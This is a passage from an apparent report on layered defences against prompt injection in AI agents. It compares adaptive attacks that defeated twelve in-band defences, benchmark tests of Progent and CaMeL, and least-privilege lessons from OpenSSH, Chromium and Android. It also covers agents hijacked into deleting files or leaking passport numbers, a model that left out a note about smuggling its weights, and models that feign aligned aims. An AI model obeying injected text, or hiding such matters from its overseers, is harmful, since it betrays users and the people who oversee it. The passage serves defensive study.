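Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three for a common reason, perhaps because all three are language models and the same style of writing misleads them. For each safeguard to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets through is then

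0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

This is fifty times as many, yet testing any one safeguard would give the same result as before. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the total at about 5%. A cruder one that misses 40% of attacks, but fails independently of the other three, would reduce it to 2%. Dung and Mai likewise think research should often favour techniques that fail in unusual conditions over more reliable ones that fail together.

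Engineers learned from work on software reliability that failures are rarely independent. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, in the hope that a bug in one will not appear in the others. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report that in experiments such versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because every team found the same parts of the task difficult. The combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

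Littlewood and Strigini apply this to attack detectors with a formula for the chance that detectors A and B both miss the next attack:

P(both miss) = Q(A) × Q(B) + cov(θ(A), θ(B)).

Q is a detector's average miss rate, and θ is its miss rate on a particular attack. The covariance (cov) is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each does better on the attacks the other tends to miss.

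In an invented example, the office assistant's mail contains two kinds of attack, hidden commands and false statements, in equal numbers. Each filter misses 10% of attacks on average, and two filters fail independently on attacks of the same kind.

| | Hidden commands missed | False statements missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Filter B, similar to A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
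| Filter C, with opposite strengths | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Both A and B | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| Both A and C | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

If the filters failed independently, 1% of attacks would get through both. More get through the similar pair, A and B, and fewer through the complementary pair, A and C, although all three filters look equally good in tests that report only an average. The gap widens if the attacker can choose the kind of attack. Someone who knows that the company uses A and B will send only false statements, which get through 3.24% of the time. Choosing one kind of attack gains nothing against A and C.

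Each layer should be especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others, an approach Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity. The best pair of detectors may therefore not be the two that perform best individually. To choose the pair, a company needs each detector's miss rate for each kind of attack, which evaluations often leave out.

Some security engineers reject such calculations because attacks are deliberate, not random. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender, unlike the attacker, does not know what is coming, so the probabilities describe the defender's uncertainty. They concede that the estimates will be rough and that intruders may exploit a hole intensively once they find it. A low average miss rate is therefore most informative about the time before the first successful attack.

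The benefit of an added layer depends on its conditional rate, the share it misses of the attacks that defeat every other layer. Measurements on AI products show how much this benefit can vary. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined many known techniques. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. An older set of safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, so about 95% of the attacks that beat the model also beat the safeguards. Each figure comes from two to three thousand attempts, so the difference could be chance. An improved set reduced the success rate to 1.4%.

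Later safeguards were even more effective, cutting the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Anthropic's strongest configuration for browser use, called auto mode, has one layer that inspects incoming data for injected instructions and another that blocks dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios.

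Anthropic states that the two layers fail independently because they act at different points. Separation removes some common causes of failure but does not establish statistical independence, and Littlewood and Strigini warn against confusing the two ideas. An attack that looks like a routine business request might pass both layers. Testing the claim requires each layer's own miss rate as well as the combined result, and for browser use Anthropic published only the combined result.

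Shared failures are a greater worry when the model itself may have an unintended aim. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for giving AI systems the aims their developers want against seven conditions in which they might fail. The methods that fit into current training with little extra work, such as learning from people's ratings or from another model's ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. For instance, a model that learns early to pretend to have the right aims could defeat all of them. A more promising pair was debate, in which models expose each other's errors before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations directly. However, both might teach lessons that the model applies wrongly in new situations. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory.

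All seven methods they consider are meant to make the model safe. They set aside monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from an unsafe model, but regard these as promising additions because they work so differently from the seven. Limits on privilege have the same advantage. A network proxy, for example, applies its list whatever the model's aims are.

This advantage disappears if the limit depends on the model it restricts. If a deceived model writes the policy, the policy can fail together with the model's judgement. An administrator's carelessness can also defeat two limits at once. For example, mislabelling the contract folder as public disables every rule that relies on the label.

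### An attacker has to get past all of them

This is true of safeguards placed in series on the only route to the loss. Suppose three safeguards stand between the supplier contract and outgoing mail, but only one stands between the contract and calendar invitations, and each misses 10% of attacks independently of the others. An attacker who uses mail succeeds 0.1% of the time, and one who uses the calendar succeeds 10% of the time. Adding ten more safeguards to the mail route would not change the success rate of attacks through the calendar.

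The remedy is to put safeguards at a step that every route shares. The assistant must read the contract before leaking it through mail, calendar or web connections, so removing the assistant's access to the contract blocks all three routes. Complete mediation does the same for actions by sending every action through the same check.

Extra copies can even give an attacker more ways to get in. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the Internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the address behind a site's name. The service continues if a single server survives, so physically destroying all of them takes close to thirteen times the effort of destroying one. But corrupting one server may be enough to subvert the whole set. If each server had an independent 1% chance of falling to such an attack, the chance of losing the set would be 1 − 0.99^13, or about 12%. A group of AI components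 that all trust one shared memory is vulnerable in the same way, because an attacker needs to deceive only one of them.

Attackers also do much better if they can defeat the layers one at a time. Getting past three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would take about 1,000 random attempts on average. That falls to ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total, if the attacker can find out which layer blocked an attempt, keep the parts of the attack that worked, and vary the rest. The automated attacker that Deep and colleagues used to extract secrets from prompts got this kind of help from partial scores. An outsider who emails the office assistant normally learns much less, as long as the assistant does not reply with an explanation of why it refused.

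Some attacks, like the false bank details in the summary for Priya, don't break any rules on tools or recipients. Only the assistant's judgement, Priya's judgement and any check in the payment software can stop them, so the company should not count its other safeguards as protection against these attacks.

### Adding a safeguard does not weaken the others

Safeguards inside a model can interfere with one another, because training changes the whole model. Anthropic tested early versions of Opus 4.5 in simulated settings and found two cases in which the model left out something it should have reported. In one, it failed to mention a fictional note from an earlier copy of itself about how to smuggle out the model's weights. Anthropic concluded that both cases were best explained as a side effect of its measures against prompt injection. A model that learns to disregard suspicious text may also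 learn to leave it out of the reports that an agent's supervisors rely on.

Training can even weaken the protection it is meant to provide. Zorz reports that training on more prompt injection attacks made agents easier to hijack.

A safeguard outside the model can do harm in other ways. A mail filter has to read every message, so an attacker who takes over this new program gets access to the whole mailbox. Littlewood and Strigini point out that every extra detector adds false alarms, running costs and delay. The company's staff may respond to the false alarms by approving requests without reading them, or its developers may leave an old permission in place because they expect the new filter to catch any abuse.

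These objections do not show that an added layer usually makes a system less safe. In Anthropic's coding tests, attackers broke Opus 5 in 13 scenarios without inspection of incoming data and in 4 with it. But a company has to test the whole arrangement before assuming such a benefit, and it has to allow for repeated attempts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer through its screen and reasoned before acting, safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attack from 14.2% to 9.1%. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 85.7% of cases without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. The small increase may be chance, but the safeguards evidently did little to stop a persistent attacker. They helped more with Claude Opus 4.6, for which VentureBeat reports success rates by the 200th attempt of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

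Some limits on privilege add software to the system. A policy checker or a network proxy, for example, must itself be secure and should hold few privileges. Deleting an unused tool or moving old contracts out of the mailbox adds no software and no new access.

### Lowering the chance of compromise and reducing the loss

Most safeguards that AI developers advertise aim to prevent a compromise. Limits on privilege can help with this by reducing the attack surface, but they can also limit the damage if a compromise occurs. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an undated brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes that the same prompt injection may do little in a tightly sandboxed agent but cause a serious leak in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

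The two effects fit into one formula:

expected loss = Σ *p*(*i*) × *h*(*i*),

where *p*(*i*) is the chance that component *i* is compromised during some period, *h*(*i*) is the resulting harm, and the sum covers all components. If one component can compromise another, *p* for the second has to include that route, and each piece of harm should count only once.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the office assistant has a 20% chance of being compromised in a year, and that a successful attacker could do £500,000 of damage by stealing contracts and writing to customers in the employee's name.

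| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with all its privileges | 20% × £500,000 | £100,000 |
| Mail from unknown senders hidden | 5% × £500,000 | £25,000 |
| Contracts moved, messages only to colleagues | 20% × £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Both changes | 5% × £50,000 | £2,500 |
| One component reads mail, another acts | 20% × £10,000 + 1% × £500,000 | £7,000 |

The effects of the two changes multiply because they act on different factors. The last arrangement lowers the harm from the reading component and the chance that the acting component is compromised. Most of the expected loss now comes from the acting component, so the company should try to improve that component next.

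Reducing the harm is especially useful against persistent attackers. If the chance of compromise matches the 2025 rates for Claude Opus 4.5, the expected loss with £500,000 at stake rises from £23,500 after one attempt to £315,000 after a hundred. With £50,000 at stake, it rises from £2,350 to £31,500. Even an attacker who is certain to succeed can then cause only £50,000 of damage, as long as the limit holds and the company stops the attacker from doing the same damage again. A defence that only makes success less likely does not cap the loss in this way.

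The ceiling also matters if the model has an unintended aim, because the company then has to plan as if *p* were close to 1. Reducing *h* would still help in that case, but making the model better at spotting hostile emails would not.

An expected loss is an average, so it does not show how likely a single ruinous loss is. Suppose that ten employees each have a restricted assistant, with a 10% chance of compromise each year and £50,000 at stake per assistant. The expected loss is £50,000 a year whether the assistants fail independently or all together. The chance of losing the full £500,000 is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they are all copies of one model and any email that deceives one deceives them all.

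## Tests of the constraints under attack

Limiting an AI component's privileges limits the damage from an attack only while the restrictions hold. Much of the evidence that they hold comes from fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the defence. A real attacker who discovers that an AI office assistant can write only to colleagues will look for a way to use those colleagues. Tests therefore need adaptive attacks, and research on defences inside the model shows how much difference adaptive attacks can make.

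### Twelve in-band defences that failed

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported a broad test of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to hold attack success close to zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. All 12 were in-band. Some added wording to the prompt, and others trained the model on examples of attacks or added a separate detector. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and checks whether it still makes the same tool calls, which would suggest that the content the agent read is controlling it.

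The researchers attacked these defences using gradients (calculations of how a model's output changes with its input), reinforcement learning, an automated search and human attackers. In the search, a language model rewrote the most promising attacks up to 800 times, receiving a score for each new version. The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 entrants and a first prize of $8,000.

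The table gives some results for 80 AgentDojo cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini as the agents. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and PIGuard is a detector.

| Defence | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
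| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack with no defence added, so any defence would have looked perfect on that test. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but it reduced utility from 74.2% to 39.2%. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised that rate to 96%.

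People did even better than the search. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

These tests favoured the attackers, who could make many attempts. In the tests of detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score. Somebody who emails the office assistant gets much less feedback. An in-band defence can also slow an attacker down without stopping the attack. In one scenario, MELON reduced the success rate of people's submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning enabled from 11.1% to 0.4%.

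Nasr and colleagues did not test limits on privilege. They left out designs that plan before reading, including CaMeL and a filter that removes unneeded tools, because in most of their scenarios the agent would have fixed its steps before the hostile text arrived, so the attack was certain to fail. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility, and they recommend testing them on tasks where outside content has to influence the steps. Their results are therefore not evidence that out-of-band limits would fail in the same way. The results still give engineers a reason to assume that a persistent attacker will eventually control what the model tries to do, and to ask what the model could then achieve.

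### Progent against adaptive attacks

Progent, which checks each tool call against policies that a language model writes and updates, is one of the few out-of-band limits that outsiders have tested in this way. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites with every injection task in that suite, and ran the experiment three times. Besides AgentDojo's standard attack, they wrote an adaptive one that tried to persuade the policy-writing model to allow the malicious action by presenting it as a routine step that had already been approved.

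| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced mean attack success about sixfold, and the results changed little from run to run. However, the Workspace suite, which is closest to the office assistant, contributes nothing to the comparison. In that suite, the small model usually read the injected instruction and carried on answering the user's question, with or without Progent. It could complete only three of the six injection tasks even when asked directly. The comparison therefore depends on 72 banking cases and 40 Slack cases.

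The lower rate under the adaptive attack is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. The adaptive attack succeeded in about one more case in banking and two or three fewer in Slack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They did not run the adaptive attack without Progent, so it is unclear how much of the 2.6% result is due to Progent and how much to a weak attack. They also tested only one template, and did not try an automatically optimised attack or one that reaches its goal entirely through tools the policy already permits.

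The result is harder to generalize because the model was small. A more capable agent could complete longer attacks, which would give Progent more to stop, but a more capable policy writer might also write better rules. The researchers, who work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds similar security tools, describe the result as preliminary. They also report that mean utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% and that each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

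*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a stronger adaptive attack. The attacker plants a piece of text and sees only how many of several users' requests it hijacks. A real attacker could plausibly learn this much by counting the payments that arrive, without knowing how the agent works. A language model then examines the earlier attempts, guesses what kind of defence is present, and writes a new version. The same text has to work on different requests, because the attacker doesn't know what each user will ask.

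Ma and colleagues applied this method to ten defences and five models. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five of the defences had kept the fixed attack's success rate close to zero. The adaptive attack raised the rate against all of them except Progent, including from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard. This is better evidence than a test with a single hand-written template, but the attacker never learned which defence was in place, so it could not deliberately target Progent's policy updates.

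Ma and colleagues distinguished tasks in which the user gives both the action and its details, tasks in which the user gives the action but outside content supplies the details, and tasks in which the user defers to that content. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind, where the user's request is too vague to yield a narrow policy.

### Longer tasks and lost work

AgentDojo can understate how much useful work a defence prevents, because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after starting. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require such a change, covering shopping, software projects and daily errands. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page may ask the agent to log in first, which requires fetching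 a code from the user's inbox.

The table gives results for four out-of-band defences. The utility figures are for runs without an attack. Before the task starts, Tool Filter removes tools that seem unnecessary. DRIFT makes a plan and checks departures from it as the agent works.

| Defence | GPT-4o, utility | GPT-4o, attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
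| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, because its program fixes the steps before the agent discovers which ones the task needs. Its attack success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of security, since an agent that stops early may never reach the hostile text. Progent can revise its policy, but it had difficulty choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful.

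A policy that only occasionally blocks a necessary step can still prevent an agent from finishing many longer tasks. If the policy allowed each necessary step 90% of the time, independently of the others, the agent could finish about 69% of tasks with 3.5 steps but only 47% of those with 7.1. The actual losses were larger. Li and colleagues had also instructed the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because agents often stopped and waited for an answer. A company whose employees approve unplanned steps might recover some of the lost work, but the requests would interrupt those employees.

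The experiment is a better test of utility than of security. It used one fixed attack, which the researchers call relatively weak against the latest models. The main comparison used older models because newer ones had probably been trained on that attack. Some of the researchers also helped build DRIFT, which kept the most utility of these four.

They considered Meta SecAlign a more practical choice because it completed 55.0% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%. That judgement depends heavily on the attack being fixed, since Nasr and colleagues had already defeated the same model with a search-based attack.

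### Limits on a command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports the least favourable results for out-of-band limits. Agents in this benchmark work on software projects by writing one shell (command-line) command at a time, with no separate tools for reading files, editing them or contacting websites. The benchmark has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, which put hostile text in places such as project files and program output.

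Progent and CaMeL expect structured tool calls, so the researchers adapted both. Their version of Progent breaks each command into the programs it runs and the places it sends or writes data to, then compares these with a list of what the task allows. Their version of CaMeL still derives a policy only from the user's request and never lets outside text change it, but it omits the original's interpreter and separate model for reading untrusted text. Both versions replace a forbidden command with a harmless placeholder.

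The researchers tested each arrangement on 200 combinations of task and attack, using the same combinations with and without the limit.

| Model | Attack success: no limit | CaMeL-style | Progent | Utility: no limit | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
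| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Neither limit clearly reduced attack success for any model. With 200 cases, the experiment could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points, but not one as large as Progent achieved on AgentDojo. The only clear change was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. In the main experiment, a spending cap had cut this model's runs short, so its low starting rate is not good evidence that it resists attacks. Progent also reduced utility by 64% to 75% for three of the four models for which the researchers recorded it.

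Meta SecAlign training did reduce attack success, from 25.8% to 11.5% for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the one with 70 billion. These attacks were again fixed in advance, so the results do not contradict the larger trained model's failure against an adaptive search.

Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions about the two out-of-band defences to their own shell-level versions. This matters because those versions have to evaluate whole command lines, and rules for command lines are harder to write than rules for single-purpose tools.

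### Why the results conflict

The three tests of Progent that report full figures differ in almost every way. Utility in this table is the share of legitimate tasks completed in runs that included an attack.

| | Re-test on AgentDojo | AgentDyn | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model shown here | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| Tasks | Short, mostly predictable | Long, with changing plans | Work on software projects |
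| Progent checks | Tool calls | Tool calls | Shell commands |
| Attack | Fixed, plus one adaptive template | Fixed | Fixed |
| Attack success without and with Progent, fixed attack | 25.8%, 4.2% | 37.8%, 1.7% | 46.5%, 43.0% |
| Utility without and with Progent | 45.2%, 27.1% | 55.5%, 5.8% | 54.0%, 17.0% |

The choice of model is probably not the main reason for the conflict, because Progent withstood the adaptive search in AutoDojo with GPT-4o-mini but made no clear difference with the same model in INFUSE. Longer tasks explain the lost utility better than they explain the lost protection, because Progent also lost most of its utility on AgentDyn, but attack success stayed below 2% with all four models.

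The point of enforcement is a more likely cause. Nguyen and colleagues also took 456 attacks that had worked against their shell agent and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with structured tools. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of this drop is chance, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded once. GPT-4o-mini also completed few of its legitimate tasks in both products. Even so, attack success seems to depend heavily on the software around the model.

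The quality of the policy may matter just as much. In INFUSE, the Progent rules blocked a great deal of legitimate work but barely changed the attack success rate. The rules may have permitted the wrong commands by being too broad in some places and too narrow in others.

The attackers' goals also differed. Many AgentDojo attacks need a recipient or a bank account that the user never mentioned, which a rule on arguments can catch. None of the 20 attacks INFUSE used to compare defences aimed to steal data. Several called for small changes to project files, such as lowering the version number of a package or giving an account more rights. A coding agent has to edit files like these to do its job, so a rule that allows the legitimate edit will often allow the malicious one.

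The tests also differ in what they count as a successful attack. AgentDojo uses a program to check whether the attacker's goal was reached. For the comparison of Progent and CaMeL, INFUSE used a language model as a judge, which read the record of each run and was told to count any sign that the agent was following the attacker, even partially. Under that rule, an agent that attempts a forbidden command may count as compromised even if the limit blocked the command. An out-of-band limit does not stop the model from being deceived, so this measure could miss much of the limit's benefit. The judge also missed 24 of 60 compromised runs in a sample that people labelled.

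INFUSE has a second measure, which checks the machine's final state for traces of the attack, but the comparison of Progent and CaMeL reports only the language model's verdicts. Results on the second measure for the same runs would help show whether the rules failed or the scoring hid their effect. Until researchers publish them, the conflict is only partly resolved. A company that copies a tool-call policy onto a shell agent should not expect the protection measured on AgentDojo.

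### What a convincing test would need

A matched baseline means that the same model attempts the same tasks under attacks of the same strength, with and without the limit. With adaptive attacks, the attacker has to adapt separately to each arrangement. Otherwise a low rate may only mean that the attack was bad, as in the re-test of Progent. The number of cases matters as well. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as

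1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 7.2% for 40 cases and 0.5% for 629. Even this figure applies only to further attacks of the same kind, not to an attacker who chooses a new one.

Tests should assume that the attacker knows the policy. In Narisetty and colleagues' proposed protocol, the attacker may also forge the apparent source of a text, mislead the person who approves requests, and try to extract information through side effects. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) goes further, with a series of attackers that ends in a fully compromised model. This model always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library, including a flood of approval requests. Because the test assumes compromise, it measures the harm the attacker can still do, regardless of how easily a particular model is fooled. It also comes closer to testing a model with an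 unintended aim, though a capable model might find attacks that are not in the library.

Researchers then need to count what actually happened. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* counts any completed action with side effects that differs from what the user's request authorises, using a program that doesn't rely on the defence. *NOMOS* (2026), which tests its developers' own system for turning written policies into checks on tool calls, shows how much the counting rule can matter. On AgentDojo's Slack suite with a Llama model, the benchmark reported a 10.5% attack success rate with the checks in place, although no malicious call that changed anything had run. The benchmark had counted some attempts that the checks blocked and some attacks meant only to influence the agent's answer.

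The benchmark also missed real harm. In nine Workspace cases in the same experiment, the Llama agent deleted things on the attacker's orders, but the benchmark did not record the attack as successful. In banking, some injected payments went to payees the user already knew. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this. A count of blocked calls would miss all of these cases. The test therefore needs to include attacks that stay within the rules, like the false bank details in the summary for Priya.

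Testers have to measure utility on tasks that resemble the intended work. For the office assistant, these would include messages with reasonable requests from colleagues and suppliers. Narisetty and colleagues would also record how often the system asks for approval and how much time and computing it adds. Real people should answer the approval requests, since a simulated user who approves everything or never makes a mistake gives little idea of how employees would behave.

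To find out which limits are worth their cost, researchers should remove them one at a time. If *H* is the harm an adaptive attacker can cause, then

contribution of a limit = *H*(all limits except this one) − *H*(all limits).

An overall result does not show how well each check works. In an early version of the experiment in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an initial check rejected 750 of 900 attacks and a later one blocked 67 attempts to delete files. In the other 83, the model attempted nothing that required special privileges. These results provide little evidence of how well the later check works, because the initial one had already stopped most attacks.

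Removing one limit at a time can also be misleading when two limits prevent the same attack. Suppose that either moving the supplier contract out of the mailbox or banning mail to outsiders would be enough to prevent its theft. Removing either limit leaves the other in place, so each appears to contribute nothing, although removing both would let the attacker take the contract. Researchers should therefore also compare an agent that has no limits with agents that each have only one.

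None of the 2026 comparisons of Progent separately varied what the agent could remember or which networks it could contact, so they don't show how much those limits would add. When researchers do vary them, the attacker has to adapt again after each change. For instance, if the agent can't email outsiders, an attacker might use calendar invitations instead.

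## What ordinary software and real incidents show

Laboratory tests of limits on AI agents go back only a few years, but engineers have applied least privilege to ordinary software for much longer, and some have measured the results. They counted how many flaws a limit would contain in a remote login program and a web browser, and how many permissions phone app developers requested but did not need.

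### Flaws contained in OpenSSH and Chromium

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a remote computer. Its server used to handle every connection with superuser rights, which let a program do almost anything on the machine. An attacker who found a programming error in the server could use it to take over the computer. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split the server in two in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*.

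One process, the monitor, keeps the special rights. A second process has none and handles all the network traffic. To do anything that requires special rights, it sends the monitor a request in a fixed format. For example, it needs a signature made with the server's secret key to prove the server's identity. The monitor makes the signature and returns it, so the key never enters the process that strangers can reach. The monitor accepts only requests that make sense at the current stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives any other. Once the user has logged in, the second process gets only that user's ordinary rights.

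Provos and colleagues then considered five security flaws in OpenSSH and a library it used. In the old design, each could give an attacker superuser rights, and three could do so without the attacker logging in. They concluded that the split contains all five. One flaw was in a compression library written by other people, so checking OpenSSH's own code would not have revealed it. Some were discovered only after the split was in place, so its designers cannot have planned around them.

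The researchers did not survey every flaw in OpenSSH's history, so five out of five is not a success rate. For a rough estimate, they counted lines of code and found that about 67.7%, including libraries, now ran without special rights. If programming errors are spread evenly, about two thirds of new ones would give an attacker no extra rights. The split required changing 2% of the existing code and adding about 3,000 lines, and logins took less than a hundredth of a second longer.

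An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can still overload the machine, exploit other computers on the local network that trust the machine, or look for errors in the monitor. The split also doesn't stop an attacker who has logged in as a user from misusing that user's rights.

A browser is closer to an AI assistant, because its main job is to process content from strangers. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, a 2008 paper by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes a similar division in the software behind Google Chrome, which the three had worked on at Google. The rendering engine turns web pages into images on the screen and runs in a sandbox without direct access to the user's files. The browser kernel fetches pages, stores passwords and deals with the operating system.

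To evaluate the design, Barth and colleagues took all 129 security flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in one year and worked out which part of Chromium each would have affected. For 87 of them, it was the rendering engine. Fifty-four of the flaws let an attacker run any code, which is the most serious kind and the one the sandbox was mainly meant for.

| Browser | Flaws that let an attacker run any code | In the rendering engine | In the browser kernel | Unclassified |
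|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 15 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Firefox | 24 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Safari | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 38 | 11 | 5 |

By this count, the sandbox would have reduced the harm from 38 of the 54 flaws, or about 70%. More sandboxing would have added little, because eight of the 11 flaws in the browser kernel came from passing unchecked input to operating system calls, and some part of a browser has to make those calls.

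The percentage is approximate because the flaws came from other browsers, whose makers counted them differently. A single Firefox entry for memory errors, for example, often covered 20 or 30 separate bugs. After building the sandbox, Barth and colleagues also learned of a flaw in their own rendering engine and wrote a test attack for it. The browser kernel stopped the attack from reading a file on the user's disk but let it retrieve pages from other websites.

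That gap was deliberate. An attacker who controlled the rendering engine could still act as the user on any website, read the passwords saved in the browser and reach a company's internal web servers. Preventing this would have broken many existing sites. For the same reason, plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's rights.

### Unused permissions on Android

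In OpenSSH and Chromium, a few specialists decided where to divide each program, whereas on a phone thousands of developers choose privileges for their own apps. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and an app had to declare the ones it wanted before installation. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) tested whether developers asked only for what their apps needed.

Their tool, Stowaway, identified the system functions an app's code called and the permissions those functions required, then compared those permissions with the ones the app requested. Android's documentation listed permission requirements for only 78 functions. The researchers found 1,259 functions with permission requirements by running automated tests on Android.

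Stowaway reported unnecessary permissions in 323 of 900 apps, or 35.8%. The researchers checked another 40 apps by hand and found that about 7% of the tool's warnings were wrong. After correcting for this error rate, they estimated that 30.4% of the 795 apps whose code Stowaway could fully analyse had unnecessary permissions. Of the apps with unnecessary permissions, 56% had only one and 94% had four or fewer.

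Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to follow least privilege but were confused about the permissions. Of the apps with an unnecessary camera permission, 81% used the phone's own camera app to take pictures, which doesn't require the permission. Some developers may have deliberately requested extra permissions early, because an app that requested more in a later version lost automatic updates.

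The study measured excess privilege, not harm. Stowaway counted a permission as necessary if the app's code used it, so an app that read the user's contacts to sell them would have passed.

### What carries over to AI components

The basic division carries over well to AI components. Willison's pair of models and IsolateGPT both keep important privileges away from any component that reads untrusted text. OpenSSH suggests that such a division can limit the damage from flaws its designers don't know about. This is even more useful for AI components, because prompt injection has no fix like the one programmers can make once they find an error in a login program.

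The narrow channel between the two parts is harder to copy in an AI system. The OpenSSH monitor receives only a few kinds of request, and it can check them exactly, since a password is either right or wrong. A model that reads the office assistant's mail has to pass on a summary in ordinary language, and no simple program can check whether that summary is true.

The estimate based on lines of code doesn't apply to AI models. It assumes that each error is in a particular piece of code, so moving code out of the privileged part moves its errors too. Engineers cannot divide a model's weights this way, so deceiving a model puts all its tools at risk, however little code surrounds it.

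Chromium's way of granting access to files would suit an AI office assistant. The user, not the web page, picks which file to upload in a window that the browser kernel displays, and this choice gives the rendering engine permission to upload that file. If an employee attached a supplier contract to her request, the software could give the assistant that document and no others, without asking her separately for permission. This approach doesn't help when she wants the assistant to find the document for her.

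However, a sandbox like Chromium's would protect the wrong things for an office assistant, because the assistant's most valuable privileges usually give it access to the user's web accounts, such as her mailbox and calendar, rather than to files on her disk.

In the Android study, developers who were trying to choose the right permissions still often chose too many, and the same could happen with AI components. But a tool like Stowaway cannot work out from an agent's code which privileges it needs, because that depends on what users will ask. A company could instead compare the privileges an agent has with those it has used over several months. This would reveal some excess, but a privilege unused since January might still be needed to close the year's accounts in December.

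### Three incidents and the privileges involved

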